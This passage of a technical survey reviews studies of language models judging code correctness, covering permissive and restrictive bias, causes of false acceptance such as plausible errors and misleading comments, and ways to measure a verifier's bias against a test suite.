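Recent models accept faulty programs far less often on some other tasks. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested models on 226 refactorings, which are rewrites meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Of these, 41 changed the behaviour and the other 185 left code that no longer compiled. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 225 of the 226 correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 214, and gpt-oss-20b about 80%. Because every refactoring was faulty, a model that called everything faulty would get a perfect score. The experiment therefore measures how often models accept faulty programs (f), but not how often they accept correct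 ones (r).

### Earlier models

Researchers had already seen some older models lean toward accepting solutions and others toward rejecting them. For *CodeJudge-Eval*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) collected 1,860 solutions that 16 language models had written for contest and interview problems. In the easiest version of the test, the judge labels each solution as accepted, a compilation error or some other error. They kept at most one solution per problem for each kind of outcome, so only 9.57% of the solutions are correct.

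A judge that always answers "accepted" would be right 9.57% of the time. Mistral-Nemo was right 9.62% of the time and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B 10.38%, which is consistent with accepting nearly every program. Accuracy alone doesn't prove that they did, since a model that always answered "compilation error" would also score about 9%.

At the other end, Gemini 1.5 Pro probably rejected nearly everything. Its accuracy was 80.38%, close to the 81.18% that results from always choosing "some other error". Its macro F1, which averages F1 over the three labels, was 33.9, compared with 29.9 for that constant answer. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 84.30%, but its macro F1 was only 38.2.

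*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reports acceptance of correct and wrong programs separately. The study used CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from open-source projects. Eight models wrote solutions, and each then judged all the solutions and the human-written originals, a total of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions.

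| Judge and language | Correct accepted (r) | Wrong accepted (f) | r − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | 72% | 50% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 46% | 35% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, Java | 82% | 79% | 0.03 |

GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight judges, had a permissive bias in Java and a restrictive one in Python, with the same prompt and benchmark. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, the smallest model, accepted about four in five Java functions whether or not they were correct. The researchers' conclusions about how well the judges worked did not change when they repeated the analysis on functions that depend only on the standard library, so lack of access to the rest of a function's project probably does not explain such errors.

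Crupi and colleagues also calculate a "bias coefficient" for each judge and each author of code, defined as the acceptance rate minus the pass rate. In Java, all eight judges had positive or zero coefficients for code written by models and negative ones for code written by people. The researchers conclude that models overrate the code of other models and underrate human code.

The coefficient alone isn't enough for that comparison. The researchers had removed every problem whose human-written solution failed its tests, so the remaining human code has a 100% pass rate and its coefficient, r − 1, cannot be above zero. GPT-4-turbo's −0.47 means it accepted 53% of the human-written Java functions, and GPT-3.5-turbo's −0.72 means it accepted 28%.

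A fairer comparison uses only correct programs. GPT-4-turbo's coefficients, together with its r and f, imply that about 41% of all the Java functions passed their tests and that it accepted about 80% of the correct functions written by models, which is still more than the 53% it accepted of the human solutions. Part of this gap may come from problem difficulty, because the human solutions cover every problem, while correct model solutions exist only for problems that models can solve. The same calculation puts GPT-4-turbo's precision in Java at about 0.50.

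Three of the same researchers later got much better results from a smaller commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) tested it on 5,641 Java programs, about 30% of them correct. The model accepted 84% of the correct programs and 23% of the wrong ones. It was still slightly permissive, but its precision was about 0.61, twice the share of programs that were correct. The test set mixed CoderEval with two collections of short exercises, and small models had written all the programs, so the wrong ones may have been easier to spot.

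### Planted bugs and natural mistakes

Researchers get the wrong programs a benchmark needs mainly by collecting a model's failed attempts or by planting bugs in correct programs. Models seem to catch planted bugs much more easily.

Crupi and colleagues found that the same judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted wrong code at different rates in two tests. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted, and used an automatic tool to create a buggy version of each by altering a piece of the code. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. In Java, GPT-4-turbo therefore accepted at most 12% of them, compared with 50% of the wrong Java functions in the main experiment.

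GPT-4-turbo accepted every original program but only 79% of the rewritten versions in Java and 64% in Python, fewer than it should have. Some of its success with planted bugs may therefore come from a tendency to reject any altered program.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors mostly in mathematics, reports a similar contrast. One language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The verifier AceMath-7B-RM, tested with wrong answers that researchers made by corrupting correct ones, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Because the models also differ, the way the wrong answers were made may explain only part of the difference.

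### Asking for explanations and fixes

The strongest evidence for a restrictive bias comes from Jin and Chen, and it rests largely on planted or minimal bugs. They paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 tasks. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python exercises) and QuixBugs (40 classic algorithms with known defects).

Five models judged every program under three prompts. The first requires only a yes or no. The second also requires a short explanation. The third requires a verdict and then, if the verdict is no, an explanation and a corrected program. Each cell below gives the share of buggy HumanEval programs accepted, followed by the share of correct ones rejected.

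| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% / 26.2% | 0.0% / 58.5% | 0.0% / 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% / 25.6% | 7.3% / 23.2% | 5.5% / 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% / 26.2% | 1.2% / 34.1% | 0.6% / 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% / 57.3% | 6.7% / 86.6% | 6.1% / 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% / 35.9% | 14.6% / 31.1% | 4.9% / 48.8% |

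Across the three benchmarks, 42 of the 45 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt show a restrictive bias, meaning that they lean towards rejection. The three exceptions are all on QuixBugs. Two are level, and the third is permissive, with Mistral accepting 40.0% of the buggy programs and rejecting 32.5% of the correct ones when asked for an explanation.

All five models were stricter when asked for a fix as well as a verdict than when asked for a verdict alone. The change was largest for GPT-4o, whose false acceptances on MBPP fell from 19 to almost none while its false rejections rose from 184 to 451. Asking for an explanation but no fix had less consistent effects, and it made Mistral more lenient on HumanEval.

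These prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation. A language model generates text in order, so if it follows the instructions, the explanation cannot influence the verdict. The request for an explanation must itself change the verdict. The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning before a verdict makes a model stricter.

For some models, the change looks like only a shift in the cutoff. Under the bell-curve model introduced earlier, Gemini's d′ on HumanEval is nearly the same with the bare prompt (2.03) as with the full one (2.01), while its criterion moves towards rejection, from 0.36 to 0.59. Llama, however, got worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones when the prompt asked for an explanation, and its d′ fell from 0.77 to 0.39.

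Jin and Chen argue that over-rejection is the main fault of language models as code reviewers. The error counts are one part of their case, and the reasons that models give are the other. They sorted the explanations behind 4,190 false rejections into categories:

| Claimed reason for rejecting a correct program | Share |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or misses a step | 48.2% |
| The program violates a requirement that the task never stated | 14.1% |
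| The program has a boundary error, such as < instead of ≤ | 13.2% |
| The program fails a requirement that the model has misread | 11.7% |

The models rarely cited problems with style or speed. They mostly reported functional faults that did not exist, often without giving an input on which the program would fail.

Some explanations contradicted the verdict, and the direction again depended on the model. GPT-4o judged which explanations did so, including its own. In 93% of its 61 contradictions, GPT-4o rejected the code but gave an explanation that favoured it. In 88% of Gemini's 147, Gemini accepted the code but described a defect in it.

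Their evidence shows that these models reject many correct programs. Whether over-rejection is the main fault depends on the pass rate, which the paired design fixes at 50%. With the bare prompt on MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs and accepted 3.7% of the buggy ones. Among 1,000 candidates with a 10% pass rate, those rates would produce 36 false rejections and 33 false acceptances. At a 1% pass rate, they would produce about 4 false rejections and 37 false acceptances. The false acceptance rate would probably be higher if the wrong programs were a model's own failed attempts.

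Jin and Chen recommend choosing the prompt based on how much harm each kind of error would do. A team that can't tolerate accepted bugs may prefer the strict prompt, even though it leads to more rejections. They also concede that a task description can have several reasonable readings, so some of the rejections they count as false may be defensible.

Small differences in set-up can matter about as much as the choice of prompt. An earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), used the same three kinds of prompt on correct programs only. In it, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval solutions with the bare prompt, compared with 73.8% in the later paper. With the full prompt, it accepted 11.0%, compared with 26.8%.

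The earlier paper also tried a prompt that asks the model to summarize what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the solutions. The experiment included only correct programs, so the model may have become more accurate or just more lenient.

Findings from other studies differ on how much prompts matter. Crupi and colleagues compared four prompts, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found only minor differences in how well verdicts agreed with test results. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which combines false acceptances and false rejections, so a prompt could make a model accept more code without much change in the score. Zhao and colleagues found that a single solved example raised GPT-4o's macro F1 from 38 to 53 on their easiest test, but adding written reasoning to the example removed most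 of that gain.

### How common permissive bias is

Eight of the ten models in Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment have a permissive bias, as do two of the ten sets in Campos and colleagues' study and one of Jin and Chen's 45 combinations. These counts can't be pooled into an overall rate, because the studies used different models, wrong programs and prompts, all of which affect the result. They do support the conclusion, which *Checking the Checkers* also reaches for model-based verifiers, that permissive bias is common but not universal.

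The direction of the bias depends on the combination of model, task and prompt. GPT-4-turbo's bias changed direction between Java and Python, and GPT-4o became far stricter when the prompt asked for a fix. A developer who measures r and f for one combination has little reason to expect the same values after changing any part of it.

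## Why wrong programs look right to a model

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models accept wrong programs: a fault is easy to miss, generated errors look plausible, a verifier may share the generator's mistakes, comments and names can sway it, and its training may have rewarded agreeable answers. Experiments on code show directly that comments and variable names change verdicts. The evidence for shared mistakes is mostly correlations found in subjects other than code, and the explanation based on training still rests largely on argument.

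### Accepting takes less than rejecting

A program is wrong if it gives a bad output for even one valid input. A verifier that doesn't run the code has grounds to reject a program only if it finds a specific fault, so it may accept a wrong program because it missed the fault.

Suppose the task is to return the largest sum of any non-empty stretch of consecutive numbers in a list, and the candidate is this:

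```python
def largest_sum(nums):
    best = 0
    current = 0
    for x in nums:
        current = max(0, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

On the list [2, −5, 3, 4], `current` takes the values 2, 0, 3 and 7, and the program correctly returns 7. The code also closely resembles a textbook method, Kadane's algorithm, which gives a reader another reason to stop checking. But on [−3, −1, −2], the program returns 0 when the right answer is −1.

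The program is correct for every list with at least one non-negative number. A reader can correctly trace dozens of ordinary examples without finding the bug. To reject the program, the reader has to think of a list with only negative numbers. The only hints in the code are that `best` starts at zero and that `current` can never fall below zero.

A small model shows what this does to the error rates. Suppose a verifier rejects a program only when it believes it has found a fault. It finds the real fault in a share p of wrong programs, and independently imagines a fault in a share q of all programs. Then

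r = 1 − q  and  f = (1 − p)(1 − q).

Setting p = 0.37 and q = 0.05 gives r = 0.95 and f = 0.60, the values for the example verifier in the earlier sections. That verifier would become restrictive if it reported nonexistent faults in more than about 39% of programs. The asymmetry between accepting and rejecting is therefore compatible with the strict models in Jin and Chen's tests, which mostly cited nonexistent functional faults when they rejected correct programs.

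The asymmetry follows from logic, but the claim that it drives real verdicts rests on argument. Experiments support one part of that claim, that models have trouble finding faults. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gave models 324 wrong submissions from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for an input on which each one fails. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, succeeded on 8.6% of them. Showing it a correct solution as well raised this only to 9.3%, and letting it run code did not help. Judging by its contest rating, the model could have solved about 48.7% of the problems from scratch.

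These bugs were unusually well hidden. Sinha and colleagues prioritized submissions that had passed all the official tests before another contestant broke them, and removed those that random inputs could break. The models also date from early 2025, and current ones are probably better at finding counterexamples. The researchers didn't ask the models for verdicts, so the experiment shows that finding a counterexample can be harder than solving the problem, but it doesn't measure how often a model that finds none accepts the program.

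Crupi and colleagues read 15 false acceptances from each of their eight judges. In 37%, the judge had missed wrong behaviour, such as failing to check for null values when the task description explicitly required it. In another 32%, the judge lacked the information that the solution had to use particular elements of the surrounding project, and in 27% the task description was ambiguous. A more careful reading of the code alone might therefore not have changed the verdict on many of these programs.

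### Errors that resemble correct code

A language model writes a program by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation, so its wrong programs tend to look like the correct ones it learned from. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied these plausible failures, which they call counterfeits, in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*. They generated programs with three families of open models and threw out the obviously broken ones. For HumanEval, for example, they kept a wrong program only if it passed at least 10% of an extended test suite. Each problem in their test sets had five correct programs and five counterfeits, so guessing would be right half the time.

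CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a program was correct about 60% of the time. They were much more accurate on correct programs than on counterfeits, which is a permissive bias. GPT-4 was accurate about 80% of the time and did not show this bias.

All four models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The researchers' second test is more useful because it suggests a possible reason for the mistakes. They showed a model a program and an input, without the task description, and asked what the program would output. Models did far worse on inputs where a counterfeit gives the wrong answer than on inputs where it happens to be right. Their wrong predictions were often exactly what a correct program would have returned. In some cases, a model predicted the correct program's output more often than the actual output of the program it was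 shown. GPT-4 also did this, but much less.

One of GPT-4's errors involved a function that is supposed to check whether brackets match. Its first lines return False if the text contains a closing bracket, so it returns False for "()". GPT-4 identified the closing bracket but concluded that the condition did not apply because an opening bracket came before it. A correct bracket checker would take that order into account, but this condition doesn't.

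This is experimental evidence that the models filled in what a program was meant to do. It doesn't prove that the same tendency caused the false acceptances, because Gu and colleagues tested the two skills separately. Some of their examples also point to a different problem, in which a model detects a fault but accepts the program anyway. GPT-4 identified that one program ignored capital consonants, then accepted it on the assumption that capitals didn't matter, even though the program fails one of the task's examples.

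The closest newer experiment gives a more favourable picture of recent models. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. They altered one operator, keyword or number in a program so that its output changed, then asked each model for the new output. They counted an answer as a "reversion" if it gave the original program's output.

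On common functions such as sorting and searching, the earlier models reverted often. The latest reasoning models in the study (QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) almost never did, and their predictions were nearly perfect. Yang and colleagues also sampled programs from a small artificial language, which the models were unlikely to have seen before. Even the weaker models rarely reverted on these programs, though they still made many mistakes. This supports the idea that models revert because a program looks familiar. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one used planted changes rather than the models' own failed attempts.

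Recent models still trace longer runs less accurately. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), the best setting predicted 93.0% of final outputs correctly for shorter inputs and 77.0% for longer ones. It predicted the program's intermediate states correctly less than 66% of the time. Models can also still reason from the code's purpose. *PyMETA* (2026), a test of how well models diagnose students' programs, found that models often reported a flaw in the algorithm when the code could not run.

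Misreading what code does is a good explanation for why older models accepted wrong short functions, but a weaker one for the newest models. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, models that can write most of the requested changes themselves still accepted more than 90% of wrong implementations. Those programs are much larger than a sorting function, so the models may have made errors tracing them, but missing a requirement would also lead a model to accept a wrong program.

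### Mistakes that generator and verifier share

A verifier may also accept a wrong program because it would have made the same mistake. A model could easily write the function above if it assumes that an empty stretch, with a sum of zero, is allowed. If it makes the same assumption when checking, it will accept 0 as the correct result for a list of negative numbers, however carefully it traces the code.

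Lu and colleagues found a pattern that fits this account, though none of their nine benchmarks involves code. They compared how 21 of their 37 models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Self-checking produced the smallest verifier gain.

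Models accepted each other's wrong answers more often when their solutions were more similar, as measured by numerical representations of the text. This held both within and across model families.

Both results are correlations, and shared mistakes are only one possible explanation. When a model checks its own work, a stronger verifier is also a stronger solver, and the mistakes a strong solver still makes may be harder for any verifier to spot. The same applies in part to checks within a family, because strong models tend to come from strong families. Similar solutions may also come from models of similar strength.

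Stronger models may also have checked their answers before submitting them. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model has already missed any mistake that remains after such a check, and Lu and colleagues suggest that a second check can add little.

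*Verification Mirage* controls better for answer quality, again outside code. It compares how often each verifier accepts its own answers about medical images with how often it accepts other models' answers, separately for correct and wrong answers. Verifiers accepted their own answers more often in both groups, but on average the gap was larger for wrong answers. A general preference for their own output would not explain that difference.

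Direct comparisons on code found much less evidence that a model has particular trouble judging its own wrong programs. Gu and colleagues had models judge counterfeits from themselves and from each other, and found no sign of this difference. The models tended to misjudge the same counterfeits.

Crupi and colleagues found no self-bias in seven of their eight judges. The exception was GPT-4-turbo. It accepted its own Java functions at a rate 41 percentage points above their pass rate, compared with 19 to 35 points for functions by other models. The difference in its verdicts was statistically significant, but the measured effect size was very small.

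These studies of code used models from 2024 or earlier. Their results may not hold for current models, because Lu and colleagues found that stronger models more often accept wrong answers when checking their own work. For now, there is weak evidence that models are especially lenient towards their own wrong programs, and much stronger evidence that they are lenient towards wrong programs in general.

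*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives limited support to the idea that each model has its own blind spots. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. When the same model reviewed the work in two separate passes, 52.2% of the errors found by either review were found by both. For reviews from two different models, the overlap was 37–46%. One review from the original model and one from GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews from the original model.

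However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer. Song also warns that the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output. Because the errors were planted, the overlap doesn't show whether a model overlooks the mistakes it tends to make itself.

Apparent self-preference can be a preference for a style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to the same MBPP exercise. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's about 64% of the time. After the researchers normalized the style of the code, no model showed a significant preference for its own. The models were comparing two programs rather than judging whether a program was correct, but the result suggests that a model may respond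 to features such as documentation without recognizing the code as its own.

### Stronger generators and harder problems

The generator's strength matters even when the verifier is a different model, at least outside code. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, then judge one another's answers. To compare the generators fairly, they measured false acceptance only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

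Verifiers were much worse at rejecting wrong solutions from strong generators than from weak ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by only 3.1 for the weaker generator and 1.2 for the stronger one.

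Zhou and colleagues think the reason is that weak models contradict themselves or make other visible slips, while strong models reason consistently from an early mistake. They had a language model look for such slips, and it found fewer in solutions by stronger generators. This makes the explanation plausible, but it is a correlation, since nobody added slips to a strong model's solutions to test whether verifiers would then reject those solutions.

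Weak generators make errors that are easier to filter out, so a verifier can bring a weak generator's pass rate close to a strong one's. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's pass rate was 10.3 points below Gemma2-27B's. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap was 2.5 points.

For code, Gu and colleagues found no such effect. Counterfeits from CodeLlama 7B and StarCoder were about as hard to judge as those from the stronger CodeLlama 34B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B. Zhou and colleagues believe visible slips make a weak model's errors easy to catch, but Gu and colleagues had already removed the obviously broken programs, which may explain the conflict. They also used generators with a narrower range of ability.

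The two studies agree more closely on the effect of problem difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often all 15 models solved a problem, and found that harder problems lowered recall but had no consistent effect on false acceptance. Gu and colleagues likewise found that counterfeits were not necessarily easier to detect on problems that a model could solve more easily.

Recall seems to fall on hard problems because verifiers often write their own solution and compare the candidate answer with it. If their solution is wrong, they reject a correct answer for disagreeing with it. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. If the same is true of code, low precision on hard programming problems comes mainly from the shortage of correct candidates, and less from verifiers becoming more lenient.

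### Comments, names and padding

The clearest experiments on code change a program's appearance without changing its behaviour. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) from a contest series for beginners. Each problem came with one correct and one wrong program, both written by people. The researchers removed all original comments, then made six kinds of change to the programs.

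The table gives recall (r) and the false acceptance rate (f) for two of the models on Python.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o, r / f | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, r / f |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% / 36.9% | 64.2% / 19.3% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% / 49.0% | 82.8% / 34.7% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% / 44.6% | 73.0% / 31.0% |
| A comment that an expert wrote it | 84.6% / 39.2% | 63.2% / 18.7% |
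| A function that the program never uses | 77.7% / 32.8% | 60.7% / 19.8% |
| A comment that a beginner wrote it | 79.6% / 29.0% | 53.2% / 13.2% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% / 17.5% | 48.7% / 14.5% |

The comment "correct code" increased acceptance the most. Its effect was even larger on Llama-3.1-70B, which accepted 16.5% of the wrong Python programs without the comment and 41.9% with it. Random variable names also usually increased acceptance. The claim of expert authorship had a small effect that varied by model.

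For GPT-4o on Python, the "correct code" comment mostly moved the cutoff further towards acceptance. Under the bell-curve model from the first section, the cutoff (criterion) moved from −0.34 to −0.70, while d′ hardly changed, from 1.36 to 1.44.

The largest drops in accuracy came instead from models rejecting more correct programs. When comments misdescribed the task, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs fell by 26.7 percentage points, the figure that Moon and colleagues highlight, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell by 29.7. Comments saying that a beginner had written the code also usually led to more rejections.

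Moon and colleagues examined names and length more closely with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Random two-letter names made it more likely to accept programs, and longer names had a stronger effect. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect across models and languages. But adding eight unused functions to each Python program raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs from 36.5% to 53.4%, and of correct ones from 79.7% to 89.3%. They compare this to the known tendency of language models to rate longer texts more highly.

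Prompting the model to write test cases before judging did not remove these effects. Gemini became stricter overall, but a "correct code" comment still raised its acceptance rate by 8.1 points for correct programs and 6.7 points for wrong ones.

Because these experiments were controlled, they establish that surface cues can cause false acceptances. It is less certain how much of the usual permissive bias comes from such cues, since GPT-4o was already permissive on programs with no comments. Programs written by language models often contain tidy explanations of what each part is supposed to do. These might have a similar effect to the "correct code" comment, but Moon and colleagues tested only human-written code.

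### Training for agreeable answers

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters prefer agreeable answers, the model may learn to agree and then be too ready to say "yes" when someone asks whether a program is correct. Song cites 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues that found evidence of the general tendency, with models adjusting their answers to what the user seems to prefer.

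Applying this to code verdicts is an inference, and the results on code only partly fit it. A general habit of saying "yes" should make models permissive across the board, but three chat models of the kind the hypothesis is about leaned towards rejection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B did so on Moon and colleagues' unaltered programs, and GPT-4o did so in most of Jin and Chen's tests.

A narrower explanation fits the evidence better. Perhaps training teaches models to go along with whatever the prompt suggests about the code, whether good or bad. That would fit Moon and colleagues' experiment, in which the comment "correct code" led to more acceptances and "a beginner wrote this" led to more rejections. It would also fit Jin and Chen's finding that models became stricter when the prompt asked for a fix, which implies that the code is wrong. But a model could pick up the same habits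 from its pretraining text, where code described as correct is probably correct more often than other code.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after the training in question. Gu, Crupi, Moon and their colleagues do not isolate its effect in their studies of code.

Lu and colleagues come closest, comparing base and further-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on subjects other than code. After the further training, the models were more likely to accept their own answers, whether correct or wrong. However, the researchers attribute the changes mainly to reinforcement learning for reasoning, not to training on human preferences. The further-trained models also solved more problems (35.4 percentage points more for Qwen3), so they had a different set of mistakes to judge. They also became much better at verifying answers from other model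 families, which a general habit of agreeing would not predict.

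## How to detect the bias against a test suite

To find out whether a verifier has a permissive bias, a developer needs a sample of candidates like those the verifier will judge in practice, each with a test-suite label and the verifier's verdict. The labels and verdicts give r and f, the shares of correct and wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. The verifier is permissive if f is greater than 1 − r. This result can mislead if the sample is unrepresentative or covers too few problems, or if the chosen measure of bias changes with the pass rate.

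### Collecting candidates and verdicts

The candidates should come from the generator that the verifier will work with, because another generator's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The developer samples several candidates per problem so that many problems have both correct and wrong ones. Discarding duplicates, as Campos and colleagues did, changes the pass rate if the generator often repeats itself, so a developer who wants the pass rate seen in practice should count the copies. Any tuning of the prompt or threshold needs a separate set of problems.

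Running the test suite on each candidate gives the labels. Crupi and colleagues first checked the suites and dropped 59 of CoderEval's 460 problems because the reference solution failed its own tests, and another 27 because the tests passed an empty function or one that only returned a fixed value. Suites that pass this check can still mislabel some candidates.

The verifier then judges each candidate without seeing the label, the test output or a reference solution, unless it will have them in practice. Each judgement should start from a fresh prompt, because an earlier exchange in the context can make a model more lenient, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri found in mathematics. The developer should fix the prompt and the rules for reading answers before looking at any labels, so that knowing the correct verdict doesn't influence how ambiguous answers are read.

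Some answers contain no verdict. In tests by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo gave a verdict on every Java function, but DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave none for 22% of the Python functions. Counting these answers as rejections makes a formatting problem look like strictness, and leaving them out distorts the rates if they are more common for some kinds of program. It is better to count them separately. Suppose a verifier accepts 480 of 900 wrong candidates, rejects 320 and gives no verdict on 100. Its false acceptance rate is 60% among the answered cases, but the rate for all 900 could be between 53% and 64%.

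The published result should give all four counts (correct and wrong candidates, accepted and rejected) and the number of problems. Readers can calculate every measure in this section from the four counts, but they cannot calculate r or f from accuracy or F1 alone.

The last step is to break the counts down by generator and by problem difficulty. The developer can measure difficulty by the generator's pass rate on each problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of models that choose the better of two pieces of code, found that irrelevant cues typically had larger effects on harder problems.

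Breaking results down by type of fault can also show which faults a verifier tends to miss. Sollenberger, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4VV*, had DeepSeek Coder 33B judge compiler-test programs, about half of which they had deliberately broken. The programs used either OpenACC or OpenMP, two standards for parallel programming. The model accepted 88% of the OpenACC files with a missing opening bracket and 20% of those whose contents had been replaced with unrelated code. For OpenMP the pattern was nearly reversed, at 26% and 96%.

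### Measures of bias that change with the pass rate

The simplest measure of bias is the acceptance rate minus the pass rate. It needs only two totals, and for the example verifier (r = 0.95, f = 0.60) at a 10% pass rate it is 0.635 − 0.10 = 0.535. Written out in full, it is

acceptance rate − π = (1 − π)f − π(1 − r),

which is the number of false acceptances minus the number of false rejections, as a share of all candidates. When most candidates are wrong, this difference can be positive even for a restrictive verifier, as it was for Qwen3-Coder on C++ in Campos and colleagues' study.

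Sollenberger and colleagues use a signed share of errors. They add 1 for each false acceptance, subtract 1 for each false rejection, and divide by the total number of errors. The result is +1 if every error is a false acceptance and −1 if every error is a false rejection. Its numerator is the same difference as before, so the two measures always have the same sign, and both change with the pass rate:

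| Measure, for the example verifier | π = 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate − pass rate | +0.535 | +0.275 | +0.015 | −0.037 |
| Signed share of errors | +0.98 | +0.85 | +0.14 | −0.61 |

At a 98% pass rate, the verifier counts as restrictive on both measures because there are few wrong programs for it to accept. It still accepts 60% of wrong programs and rejects only 5% of correct ones.

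The signed share gives the right direction when half the candidates are correct, as in Sollenberger and colleagues' test. DeepSeek Coder scored +0.717 on the OpenACC files, a clear permissive bias. On the OpenMP files it scored close to zero (−0.031), even though it accepted 58% of the broken files and only 39% of the intact ones, which is worse than chance. A measure of bias therefore needs to be reported with a measure of how well the model distinguishes correct code from broken code.

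### Measures of bias without the pass rate

The most direct measure of the bias is the difference between the two error rates, f − (1 − r). A positive value means a permissive bias by the definition used here. In the example, the difference is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 at every pass rate. This measure requires no assumptions about how the verifier reaches its verdicts.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, interpret the same two rates through a simple model of guessing. They suppose that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability Pc. In the remaining cases it guesses, and says "correct" with probability P+, whatever the truth. A correct candidate can then win acceptance through a right verdict or a lucky guess, and a wrong candidate only through a guess:

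r = Pc + (1 − Pc)P+  and  f = (1 − Pc)P+.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives Pc = r − f, which is the discrimination. Rearranging the second gives P+ = f / (1 − Pc). For the example, Pc is 0.35 and P+ is 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92. Under this model, the verifier determines the answer about a third of the time and outputs "correct" in 92% of the remaining cases. P+ is above 0.5 exactly when f is greater than 1 − r, which matches the definition of permissive bias.

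Thakur and colleagues applied the model to judges that compared trivia answers with reference answers. P+ was above 0.5 for most of the judges, including 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.90 for Llama 3 70B. A high P+ does little harm if the judge rarely guesses. By the formula, Llama 3 70B, with a Pc of 0.87, accepted only about 12% of wrong answers, while Llama 2 70B, with a P+ of 0.99 and a Pc of 0.66, accepted about 34%.

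The model's two parameters can reproduce any pair of rates in which r is greater than f, so a perfect fit is no evidence that verifiers guess this way. When r is smaller than f, the model gives a negative Pc, which cannot be a probability. For the OpenMP files, Pc would be −0.19.

Signal detection theory assumes that the verifier gives each program a score and accepts those above a cutoff, rather than guessing. As the first section explained, d′ = z(r) − z(f) measures how far apart the scores of correct and wrong programs lie, and the criterion c is the position of the cutoff. In the example, d′ is 1.39 and c is −0.95. The negative c means that the verifier leans towards acceptance.

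The guessing model and the bell curves both reproduce the example's r and f, but they predict different values if the developer removes the bias. In the guessing model, Pc stays at 0.35 and P+ falls to 0.5, which gives r = 0.675 and f = 0.325. In the bell-curve model, d′ stays at 1.39 and the cutoff moves to the midpoint, which gives r = 0.76 and f = 0.24. A developer whose verifier produces scores can change the threshold, measure r and f again and see which prediction is closer.

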